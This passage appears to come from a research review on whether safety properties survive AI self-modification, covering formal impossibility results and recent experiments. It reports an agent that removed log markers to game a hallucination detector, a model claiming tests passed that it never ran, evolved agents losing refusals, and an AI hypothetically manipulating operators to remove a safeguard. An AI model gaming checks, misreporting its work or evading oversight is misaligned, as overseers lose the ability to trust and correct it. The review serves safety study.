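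### Searching for one good rewrite

An agent doesn't have to judge every possible rewrite, since it needs only one good rewrite at a time. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a search program that takes as input the current program and the code of a generator that lists proposals. The search program must return an improvement from the list if there is one, and otherwise report that it found none.

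This is also impossible in general. Let the generator list a new program *q* first and then nothing but copies of *p*. This time, *q* runs the search program on this generator, outputs 0 if the search returns *q*, and outputs 1 otherwise. The search has three options:

- If it returns *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is not an improvement.
- If it returns a copy of *p*, that is not an improvement either.
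- If it reports that it found none, then *q* outputs 1, so the search has missed an improvement.

The search program fails even though it can read the generator's code.

### What a gate that demands proofs will miss

A gate can easily have just one of the two guarantees, since rejecting every rewrite makes it sound and accepting every rewrite makes it complete. A more useful sound gate accepts a rewrite only if it comes with a proof, in a fixed and sound proof system, that the new program scores higher. The Gödel machine works this way.

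Moser and colleagues show that such a gate misses infinitely many improvements:

1. By going through all possible proofs in order, a computer could list every pair of programs, old and new, for which the gate would accept the change.
2. No computer can list exactly the pairs in which the new program really is better. Such a list would identify every program that never outputs 1 when given 0. Running programs identifies all those that do output 1, so the two methods together would settle the question for every program, which Rice's theorem forbids.
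3. The gate's list therefore leaves out some true improvements. If it left out only finitely many, a programmer could add them by hand and obtain the impossible list.

With this particular score, the hard part is always proving that the *old* program is bad. If the new program outputs 1, running it proves that it does. An agent that could prove that its current program scores 0 would therefore miss no improvement.

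If the score depends on something never happening, such as the tank overflowing, the difficulty moves to the new program. No finite run can show that a controller will never flood the tank. Even if the agent completely understands its present controller, the gate will reject infinitely many safe successors.

Rejecting infinitely many programs may still be a small loss, because infinitely many different programs can produce any given behaviour, and the gate may reject one but accept another that does the same thing.

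### What bounded testing restores

Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by limiting what the gate has to measure. The gate limits each program to T steps, the number of proposals, and the time the generator may take to produce each one. It then runs everything within those limits. A program now gets a point only if it gives the right answer within T steps. By this score, the gate never accepts a program that isn't better, and it finds an improvement whenever the permitted proposals include one.

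The self-referential trick fails here because the gate takes longer to run than any program it tests. Suppose T is 1,000 steps and the gate examines up to 50 proposals. A full check may take 50,000 steps or more, so a proposal that ran the whole check itself would run out of time and score 0. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them before it starts testing.

Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that act in an environment, but only if the environment is simple enough to calculate, with finitely many actions and observations, known probabilities and rewards, and a limit on the number of turns. With 10 possible observations per turn and 20 turns, there could still be 10²⁰ histories to check, so a practical gate would have to test a sample.

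### Five improvements that halve the true score

A gate can ensure that every rewrite raises the measured score and still let the true score fall each time. Suppose an agent has ten tasks. Its true score is the number it eventually solves, and its measured score is the number it solves within the time limit. The first program solves all ten, but each slightly after the limit. Each rewrite then lets the agent solve one late task in time but makes it unable to solve another late task.

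| Rewrites accepted | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved late | Not solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five rewrites because each one raises the measured score, which goes from 0 to 5 overall. Meanwhile, the true score falls from 10 to 5. None of these programs refers to the gate or tries to deceive it.

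A gate that allowed no loss would have stopped Tětek and colleagues' chain of 45 policies at the first step. Here the gate allows no loss in the measured score but still accepts every rewrite. Comparing each program with the original instead of its predecessor wouldn't help, because the original has the lowest measured score.

The example works only if late answers have some value. If they have none, the measured score is the true one and the agent has really improved. Otherwise, the builders can detect the loss by retesting with a longer time limit. Moser and colleagues suggest a short limit for each round and an occasional longer test. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

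### Rewrites that outgrow the evidence

Even tests that measure the right thing can mislead an agent if it fits itself too closely to a limited sample. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies this problem for an agent that learns from examples to make predictions and can rewrite how it learns.

Such an agent chooses a predictor from a family. The family's VC dimension, a standard measure of its flexibility, is the largest number of examples for which it can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Suppose each example is a number between −1 and 1, and each predictor answers yes where its polynomial is positive. If the polynomials are straight lines, the family can produce all four patterns for two numbers but not all eight for three, so its VC dimension is 2. For polynomials of degree *d*, the VC dimension is *d* + 1.

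An agent that judges rewrites by how well they fit its present examples can keep raising the degree of its polynomial, because the best fit never gets worse. With 50 examples that have different inputs, a polynomial of degree 49 can match any answers, including random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict new examples correctly.

The guarantee is that, given enough examples, the agent will probably do almost as well as the best predictor available to it, whatever the source of the examples. Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the set of all predictors the agent could reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each family of predictors separately is not enough. A family with only one predictor has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that can move freely among infinitely many such families may in effect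 be able to choose any predictor.

To stay within the limit, they propose a rule called Two-Gate, which accepts a rewrite only if it passes two checks:

- **Validation:** the error on a separate set of examples must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which the measured error is likely to differ from the true error, and τ is the improvement the builders require.
- **Capacity:** the new family must lie inside a reference family that the builders fixed in advance, with a VC dimension no greater than a limit K that depends on how much data they have.

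Suppose ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, so the measured error must fall by at least 5 points. If it falls from 20 per cent to 15, the old true error was at least 18 per cent and the new one is at most 17. With high probability, every accepted rewrite therefore reduces the true error by at least τ. The same validation examples can serve for many rewrites, because ε bounds the gap between measured and true error for every predictor in the reference family at once, provided that the family and the thresholds are chosen without using those examples.

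The rule requires a lot of data. For K = 100 and 95 per cent confidence, reducing ε to 2 percentage points takes roughly 260,000 validation examples, ignoring a constant factor. The rule also limits the number of rewrites. If the agent starts with a true error of 30 per cent and the best predictor in the reference family has an error of 10 per cent, the agent can accept at most 20 rewrites that each lower its true error by one percentage point.

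Wang and colleagues assume that the examples are independent and come from a source that never changes, which is unlikely for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. They also assume that the validation error is a fair sample of the error that matters, so Two-Gate offers no protection against a misleading time limit. Without a capacity limit, a worst-case guarantee fails, but large neural networks often learn well without that guarantee, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. To show that an agent would repeatedly rewrite itself past any limit, they assume that its utility function rewards capacity for its own sake.

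The same researchers later connect the result to correction by people. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that if an agent becomes too flexible for the amount of feedback it receives, it may treat each correction as a special case. It would then behave well where people had corrected it and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. Correctability could plausibly disappear this way without any resistance from the agent, but the theorem about prediction does not show that it will.

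### Can an algorithm tell whether a property will survive?

Gumbau Mezquita addresses invariants directly. He represents self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. The rule preserves a safety property for a given program if the program and its successor both have the property or both lack it. He proves that no algorithm can determine for every program whether this is so, under three main assumptions:

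- The successor's behaviour depends only on the old program's behaviour, not on how its code is written.
- A program that never produces any output lacks the property, and so does its successor.
- At least one program has the property but has a successor that lacks it.

Under these assumptions, whether the rule preserves a program's property depends only on the program's behaviour, and the rule preserves it for some programs but not others, so Rice's theorem applies.

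He concludes that even for a program known to be safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe. This doesn't follow from the theorem, as his own example shows. In it, a program has the property if it answers every input, and the rule produces a successor that answers at most one. Every program with the property therefore loses it, so for a program known to have it, the correct prediction is always "no". The theorem holds in this case only because no algorithm can determine which programs have the property to begin with.

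The conclusion is true for some other rules. Suppose the property is "outputs 0 when given 0", and the successor outputs 0 when given 0 only if the old program eventually stops when given 1. Predicting whether a program with the property will keep it then requires solving Turing's problem.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that lasting certification is possible only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing, but his third assumption excludes the obvious counterexample. Suppose the tank controller may rewrite itself in any way, but the rule always passes the result through a limiter that keeps the valve from opening more than 20 per cent. The controller's behaviour can keep changing forever, and one short proof shows that no successor will ever exceed that limit. The theorem therefore applies only to rewriting processes that sometimes break the property.

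The first assumption excludes proof-based gates for a different reason. Two programs can behave identically, but only one may come with a proof that the gate can check. The gate accepts that one and rejects the other, so what the agent does next depends on the program's code as well as its behaviour.

His results on testing are harder to avoid. If a check observes only what a program does on inputs 0 to 1,000, the program can pass and still behave unsafely on input 1,001. If the next check covers 1,001, the next version can behave unsafely on 1,002 instead. A finite set of tests can miss the fault at every stage, though a check that reads the code may find it.

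### Invariants inside code that the agent can rewrite

The limiter survives in this example because the rule that produces successors never changes. An agent that can rewrite all its code could also rewrite that rule. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) argues that no safety invariant written inside such an agent is secure.

Their model is a program that contains a complete description of itself. At each stage, it simulates its own code for a limited time, an evaluator assesses the result, and a modifier writes the next version. They claim that any such program can turn into any other program in a finite number of steps, including one without the safety rule. An evaluator that vetoes such changes gives no permanent protection, because it is also code that the program can rewrite. They conclude that hardware, other software or people must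 enforce an unconditional invariant from outside, where the program cannot write.

The proof replaces the agent's evaluator with one that accepts everything, and its modifier with one that works through every possible text until it has stored the target program. A last step installs that program. This shows that no part of the code is write-protected, but not what a particular agent will do. Under Zhang and colleagues' definitions, a program's existing evaluator and modifier determine its next version. A program whose modifier always returns the code unchanged fits those definitions and never becomes anything else, so their claim that every program is reachable from any starting point is too strong. They do note that a real evaluator restricts which changes the system makes.

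Being able to remove a safety rule doesn't give an agent a reason to remove it, as with Gandhi and the pill. But the argument does show that an internal invariant depends on every part of the process that protects it. A hardware fault, an intruder or an error in the evaluator could remove the rule, and the program may then have no way to restore it.

Outside enforcement may also fail, since Omohundro expected a capable system to try to get around a barrier protecting its code. Two-Gate has the same problem, because an agent could gain by weakening the check that blocks its rewrites. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to it to preserve the same capacity limit, but they do not claim to have solved the problem.

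### How far can an agent rely on rewrites it can verify?

These impossibility results concern procedures that must be right about every program. An agent can avoid them by considering only rewrites it can verify, as chip designers do with their circuits. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted settings.

The reply is strongest for properties that a machine can check one action at a time. Suppose a successor never floods the tank, but nobody can prove it. The builders can add a limiter that checks each proposed setting against an accurate model of the tank and shuts the valve if the setting would cause a flood. Since the successor is in fact safe, the limiter never acts, and the valve settings are the same as without it. But the combined program is easy to prove safe. If the gate accepts only successors with such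 a limiter, it rules out no safe behaviour, though the checks take extra time.

This depends on having a precise description of a flood, a way to predict one, and an action that is always safe. We have none of these for an invariant such as "do what people would want if they knew more". Proving a theorem about a badly chosen substitute would repeat the mistake in the reward-channel example, where the AI satisfies its theorem by increasing a number in a register.

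The reply is also weaker if the agent tries to improve the gate. While the gate stays fixed, the builders can examine it once and rely on it for every later rewrite. If a successor has a new gate that uses an equally strong proof system, the Löbian obstacle returns, because the old gate would have to prove that whatever the new one proves is true. An agent could keep its old gate forever, but then it could never improve the part of itself that limits which other improvements it can make.

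For today's systems, the main difficulty is more basic, because they lack the protection of verified rewrites. Zhang and colleagues review AI systems that modify their own prompts, code or weights, and find that their designers have replaced formal guarantees with statistical estimates and benchmark scores. The drift example fits these systems better than a program that deliberately contradicts its gate, because drift requires only a test that leaves out something people care about.

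## Do safety properties survive in AI systems that modify themselves today?

Safety properties often do not survive self-modification. In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, AI systems that improved at coding or computer use also became less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes within a few rounds. Simple remedies only partly reversed this decline.

Unlike the tank controller, each of these systems runs on a large language model. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) divides such an agent into the model, its memory, its tools and the interface that assembles its prompts and interprets its output. Some systems retrain the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while others change only the memory, tools or interface. A system keeps a change because the change led to a good test score or good feedback, without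 proving anything about its successor. Usually a fixed program around the agent, not the agent itself, decides which changes to keep.

### Tests in place of proof

The Gödel machine installs a rewrite only after proving that it is useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, drop this requirement because they consider such proofs impossible in practice. Even a tool for running tests, for example, may help a coding agent in one setup but confuse it in another. Their system instead makes the change, then measures the result.

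It starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that calls a ready-made language model and has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round has five steps:

1. A fixed selection program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring high scorers with few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
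4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, up from 20.0 per cent for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model never changed, so the gains came from better tools and procedures, such as making several attempts and choosing the best. The gains also carried over to another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

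The fifth step is a very loose test, because a new agent doesn't have to outscore its parent. The line that led to the best agent twice passed through agents that did worse than their parents, so a rule requiring improvement every time would have ended that line. The one invariant is that every agent in the archive can edit code, and it holds because the agents cannot modify the program that enforces it.

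This loop does not test for safety. The researchers relied on isolated environments, time limits and a record of every change, and found no harmful behaviour. They warn that if a benchmark does not measure safety, the loop could worsen misalignment with each generation.

Later systems also rely on measured performance. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a task.

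### A perfect score with the problem unsolved

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also used their system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result instead of using the tool. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the researchers made the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers instructed each agent not to change the markers and gave it a score from 0 to 2.

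One agent reached 2.0 after only two modifications. The second modification removed the markers from the log, so the detector found nothing even though the fault remained. Another agent scored 1.67 without removing the markers, by trying to stop the invented calls. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and found that such false solutions were more common when they left it visible.

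Like the AI in Yudkowsky's reward-channel example, the agent that removed the markers passed the formal test without doing what its builders wanted. Selection by score alone would have favored it over the agent that scored 1.67.

### Better at the task, worse at refusing

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured safety along four paths of self-modification: the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, meaning the sequence of steps it follows. They use "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to harmful results nobody intended. These are their main before-and-after results:

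| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With a simple remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute Zero, smallest base model) | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Weights (SEAgent) | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

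In Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, yet all four models tested became less safe. Safety fell most where the new skill could be used for harm. Two models specialised in code refused just under a third of requests for malicious software before self-training, and 0.6 and 5.0 per cent afterwards.

SEAgent operates a computer by looking at the screen, and trains itself on tasks of increasing difficulty. Before training, it refused to insert a horrific picture into a video to frighten people, but afterwards it complied. In tests with phishing websites, its rate of unsafe completions rose from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent. The rate rose in eight of the ten scenarios and fell in one. That scenario involved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep automated programs out, and its rate fell from 44.4 to 12.5 per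 cent. The researchers used 140 cases in all, so the figure for each scenario is based on very few.

The overall rise to 55.3 per cent shows that this agent became clearly less safe, but it was not unusually unsafe for its time. *RiOSWorld* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports an average of 59.6 per cent for the agents it covers, none of which had gone through SEAgent's training. That average comes from the full set of 492 tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

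SE-Agent, an unrelated system despite its name, leaves its weights unchanged and writes down lessons from past attempts. After three rounds on 50 ordinary programming problems, it refused far fewer requests for malicious code when the resulting lessons were in its prompt. Some of the drop may come simply from having more text in the prompt.

Memory can also cause a sudden loss of safety. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. This fits the simple model in which each change has some chance of destroying an invariant. The safety of the self-trained models instead declined gradually over 200 training steps. A check that compared each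 version only with the one before might have accepted every step, as in Tětek and colleagues' chain of policies.

AFlow searches for a better sequence of steps. After 20 rounds on coding problems, it had settled on a workflow that generates three answers independently and then chooses one. The researchers found that the last step tended to choose the more detailed answer, even when that answer was more harmful. As a rough estimate, if each attempt independently refuses 36.3 per cent of requests, and the system refuses only when all three attempts do, the system will refuse 0.363³, or about 4.8 per cent. The measured rate was 5.6 per cent. The workflow could therefore lose most of its refusals without any single attempt becoming less safe.

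The study has no baseline for tools. In 25 tests, agents could first create a tool and then faced a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, they behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, the most cautious of six models refused to turn 7.28 per cent of them into tools. When told to check whether the project was safe, it refused 69.0 per cent. These results show that agents can easily acquire dangerous tools, but not that they lost a safety property.

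The remedies in the table were a short round of safety training, an instruction to treat memories as references, not rules, and an instruction to consider safety when combining answers. None returned an agent to its starting level.

### Faults that successors inherit

A fault can also pass from one version to the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of improvement. The benchmark included tasks with self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects, so the rewriting agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

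In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why such faults persist and what removes them. They gave language models small programs that worked correctly and, in most runs, asked for more efficient versions. The programs handled four kinds of permission: access to a user's session, writing files inside an allowed folder, approval to use a tool, and a user's consent to an action.

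The safety property was that a program must never do anything its current permissions forbid. A separate record of its actions prevented it from passing by hiding a forbidden action. To count as fully correct, the program also had to complete all permitted work, so refusing everything was not enough.

The language model that did the editing stayed fixed. In each generation of the core experiments, it wrote two new versions, tests determined which versions were eligible, and a selection rule chose which one to run. The researchers gave competing rules the same starting programs and workloads to vary one decision at a time.

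In the main example, the original program checks permission before every action. A more efficient version stores the result and checks again only when the permission's version number changes, and it passes every test. The service then introduces delegated permission, so one user's access can depend on a grant to someone else. Revoking that grant does not change the version number of the permission that depends on it, so the more efficient version keeps acting without permission.

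The researchers introduced changes of this kind after four generations in 72 histories. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 were now unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to miss permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct, as did every original program. Proof alone would not have prevented the failures, because someone could have proved the shortcut safe under the old rules, and that proof would not have applied once the rules changed.

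### What kept unsafe programs running

When the editor revised the current program using the new tests, it quickly repaired the unsafe programs. Failures persisted when the system instead chose programs from an archive based on their old scores. The researchers built this system from parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolving code. In 22 of 48 histories, it was still selecting an unsafe program after 100 rounds, even though the archive contained a correct alternative in all 22.

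Updating the scores with the current tests solved most of the problem. After 60 rounds, none of the 48 selected programs failed those tests. On combinations of events that the tests did not cover, 3 were unsafe, compared with 25 under the old scores.

In the 72 histories, 22 unsafe programs were left running at the end when the system retested only the program that the editor was about to revise. When it retested the program that was about to run, none were left, at least by the tests it used.

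A failure can also persist when the rules stay the same. If the current program and both new versions fail, a system may keep the current program because it has nothing better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each try to repair the same 42 failed programs. In 14 of the 84 attempts, the current program and both new versions failed. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while returning to the original made them all safe. Rejecting every new version protects the tank controller because its current code is safe, but it doesn't help once the current program has failed.

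Repairs also worked better when they started from the original program. Three other editors worked on the same 42 failures for six generations. Fourteen cases remained unsafe when they revised the failed programs, compared with one when they revised the originals.

In runs of 12 generations, the researchers tried testing every version in full and returning to an earlier program that still passed. Both methods ended with fully correct programs that cost over 43 per cent less to run on average, not counting the cost of the tests. But these experiments had advantages that builders of more general systems may lack, including an original program known to be correct and a rule precise enough to test.

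### Measuring drift without an exact test

Where no exact test exists, builders can at least measure how much a system has changed. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a Goal Drift Index, which tracks changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution of a system's output. The method also sets constraints that each round of self-modification must satisfy and estimates when further rounds become risky. The paper reports that output improved on three types of task while alignment stayed stable by these measures.

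The constraints are all-or-nothing. The paper also does not establish how well the drift detector would withstand deliberate evasion, a risk illustrated by the agent that removed its markers. Correcting a mistake and losing a value both move the system away from where it began, so an index of change can't easily distinguish them.

### Erosion without a decision

These experiments show that safety can erode over short periods when a system updates itself for another purpose and nothing protects its safety. They do not test the argument about Gandhi's pill, which applies to an agent that can foresee a change and refuse it. SEAgent's weights changed because a training procedure favoured completing tasks, and the agent had no chance to reject the new weights. In the permission experiments, the editors modified small separate programs, not themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrote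 their own code but not the underlying language model, and a fixed program decided which agents to keep.

It is also unclear whether a model that refuses harmful requests has a goal to protect. Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training is shallow and wears away easily. If so, the models may have lost a trained habit, which is weak evidence about whether a more capable agent would defend a goal that guided its decisions.

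There is little evidence even that safety properties erode in the systems closest to the formal agents, those that revise their own method of improvement and use the new method in later rounds. Pu and colleagues find that studies of these systems concentrate on capability gains and pay less attention to whether constraints survive or whether people can still intervene effectively.

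## Does the problem have to be solved before self-improving AI is built?

AI systems that modify themselves already exist, but nobody has found a general way to keep an invariant in them. Researchers disagree about whether such a method is needed before these systems become much more capable. Those who say it is needed argue that a safeguard is unreliable if the AI would prefer not to have it. The main reply is that an AI that shared human values and reasoned as well as people do would choose its successors sensibly, so researchers should focus on building that first AI. This is a good answer to the demand for a complete theory of self-modification, but people would still need a reason to trust the first AI.

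### Safeguards that an AI would keep

Suppose the tank controller's goal is to deliver more water, and the limiter on its valve reduces how much it delivers. Its builders can lock the limiter in place, but the lock has to hold against every later version, including versions that understand the lock better than the builders do. Demski describes such builders as, in effect, fighting their own system. He thinks they should choose safeguards that the AI would keep if it had the choice, even if they never intend to let it modify itself.

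Demski and colleagues point out that an AI might also get rid of a safeguard by manipulating people. The controller could persuade its operators that the limiter was faulty, and locking its code would not prevent that. They also warn that a safeguard is unlikely to last by itself. If the controller keeps its limiter only because it predicts floods accurately, its successors must also predict floods accurately to keep it.

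Trust in their sense, which means not wanting to modify the other party, covers much more than an AI's trust in its successor:

| Who trusts | Whom | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | A later AI | Whether safeguards last through rewrites |
| Any agent | Any agent | Whether a way of making decisions recommends its own replacement |
| People | An AI | Whether people would have cause to wish they had built it differently |
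| An AI | People | Whether it lets people correct it without interfering |

The best answer to Demski is that a lock may not have to hold forever. Builders could confine an AI for a few years while they used it to develop something safer. But the AI would be helping to design its successors during that time, which would give it its best opportunity to get around the lock.

*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* also argues for starting early because foundational research possible today will make it easier to develop aligned systems later. In a comment on Dewey (2017), *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, worried that a few early choices might make an advanced AI extremely difficult to align afterwards, though he did not expect its code to be free of bugs or literally proven safe. His example was the C programming language,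 whose designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The decision seemed small, but it was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

### Leaving successors to the first aligned AI

In an essay on Arbital, Christiano argues that most of the difficulty lies in building the first AI. Suppose that an agent, A, wants to maximise U, a utility function that represents what people value, and that A estimates things as accurately as people do. When A decides whether to build another agent, B, it has to estimate how large U will be if B exists. This is a question like any other, so A will answer it as accurately as people would and won't predictably overrate or underrate B. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that they can safely leave any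 remaining work to such an AI.

One objection is that a long series of rewrites requires far more confidence in each one. Christiano replies that he expects tens of important changes, not billions. His reason is that ten improvements of 30 per cent each multiply efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or nearly 14, and by then the AI's design abilities have made the builders' original work obsolete. If each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the invariant, the invariant has a 97 per cent chance of surviving 30 changes, compared with 37 per cent for 1,000.

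However, each of these changes would combine many smaller ones, any of which could go wrong. If each combined change has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking the invariant, the invariant has only a 74 per cent chance of surviving 30 of them. Christiano replies that related changes tend to fail together, so the risks don't simply add up. He also thinks that truly dangerous bugs are rare, because they would have to change what the system is trying to achieve while leaving its behaviour almost exactly as intended. Earlier versions could monitor their successors for signs of such a bug.

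Christiano adds that bugs are hardest to deal with when an adversary is searching for them, which is not generally the case in AI design. But the coding agent got a perfect score by removing the markers from its log, which suggests that bugs can be found and exploited without an adversary. In Christiano's favour, the researchers noticed the trick when they looked at what the agent had done.

Another objection is that builders might leave out some valid form of reasoning, which the AI would then regard as an error and leave out of every successor. Christiano expects an effective reasoner to adopt any pattern of reasoning that leads to correct predictions. He thinks an agent can learn to trust itself in the same way, from its record. It would treat its earlier judgement as strong evidence, as it would a wise colleague's, but new information could overturn it. This is persuasive for beliefs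 that experience can correct, but experience does not correct a goal, and Christiano assumes that A has the right one.

Christiano's assumption about A's judgement also makes the problem look easier than it is. People can't yet reliably tell whether to trust an AI more capable than themselves, and an AI with human-level judgement would have the same difficulty. It could recognise this and wait, as a careful person would. Christiano accepts that waiting could let less careful competitors get ahead and that research done in advance might save time, but he doubts it would save much.

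Before people delegate anything to A, they also have to establish that it shares their values. Delegation therefore replaces the question of whether an AI can trust its successor with the question of whether people can trust an AI. Demski and colleagues consider the second question perhaps the more important.

Salib (2026) argues more optimistically, in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, that an AI able to improve itself would probably avoid doing so, because it would have much the same reasons to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear advanced AI. He allows that some AIs might fail to recognise the danger, and that others might solve the alignment problem and improve themselves without risk. But an AI that missed the danger could build a harmful successor by accident, and one that had solved the alignment problem could preserve its own goals perfectly even if they were bad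 for people. Such caution also would not help an agent like SEAgent, which had no say over its new weights.

### Proofs about an uncertain world

Even someone who wants a solution before building self-improving AI may doubt that it could be a proof. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that an agent can prove statements about the world only relative to its model of the world. That model is approximate because the agent has seen only part of the world and has limited computing power. It also depends on a prior, and Hibbard considers any choice of prior arbitrary. So at best the agent can show that a statement has some probability of being true. The same applies to statements about the agent itself, because it runs on physical hardware and the laws of physics are not settled.

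Hibbard also doubts that builders can state ethical goals in a form suited to proof. An agent that must never kill anyone or allow anyone to be killed may have no permitted action when one person is about to murder another. An agent told to minimise deaths must find the best action, and real agents can only approximate it. Hibbard's own theorem, that a self-modifying agent will keep its policy, assumes that the agent maximises expected utility exactly.

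Hibbard would instead estimate the probability of failure and minimize it. In his design, an AI first builds a model of the world without pursuing its final goal. The designers let the next version act only once they estimate that the errors in the model and the utility function are small enough. The AI's program includes tools that check proposed improvements by proof where possible and otherwise by tests on sample inputs.

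The strongest reply is that few defenders of proof wanted certainty about the world. Yudkowsky had already disclaimed it in 2004. According to MATS, Demski accepts that nobody can prove absolute safety without assumptions, and wants researchers to state their assumptions and connect them rigorously to the conclusion.

Estimates of risk also depend on a prior. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a fault that will appear only when the AI becomes more capable than it was in any test. Successful tests are equally likely with or without that fault, so even a million of them leave the estimate at 10 per cent. The designer can lower it only by other means, such as an argument about how the AI works.

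Hibbard also agrees with Demski about motive. He would not give the AI any action that directly modifies its program. But the AI could build another agent to perform what he calls "brain surgery" on it, and he thinks such indirect routes are too subtle to filter out. So he thinks the designers have to remove the AI's reason for wanting to change its program.

### Keeping the top level fixed

A less general solution might be enough if part of the system never changed. In an online discussion with Demski, another researcher suggested keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed while the rest of the system becomes very capable. For example, the programmers of AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, wrote its search and training procedures. Those procedures stayed the same while its neural network learned which moves were promising and improved enormously. The researcher thought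 a fixed top level might make it easier to prove, or at least argue convincingly, that a system would end up with some desirable property.

A fixed top level, like a fixed gate, would help with the Löbian obstacle. But Demski replied that if nobody understands the algorithm the system learns, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. A guarantee about what the learning process eventually converges to would not be enough, because an interesting system would take too long to converge.

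The other researcher answered that a good enough guarantee would show that any such agents were too limited to improve themselves, but did not expect people to work out how to train such systems within two decades. So the proposal replaces the problem of trusting a new top level with the problem of understanding what a fixed top level produces. That may be worthwhile if tools for inspecting neural networks improve quickly.

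### A funder's assessment in 2016

In 2016, Open Philanthropy assessed whether MIRI's research was worth supporting. It examined five papers and results that MIRI had chosen from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers took part. Daniel Dewey, who worked for Open Philanthropy, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

Most reviewers found MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy, the funder, compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, though it had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years. It was unsure of its verdict because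 few people were qualified to judge the work, and it credited MIRI with drawing early attention to the alignment problem.

Only one of the five items, Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem-prover paper, was about an agent reasoning about itself, and its outside reviewer thought it technically impressive. The other four were about uncertainty over mathematical facts. The judgement that progress was slow is therefore weak evidence about work on the Löbian obstacle, though the judgement about relevance applied to the whole agenda.

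MIRI (2016) replied that the criticisms were generally reasonable, but that two papers the reviewers had thought unimportant had led directly to logical induction, which no outsider had yet reviewed. The following year, an outstanding machine learning researcher reviewed logical induction very favourably. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years, made largely because of that review, although the funder remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall.

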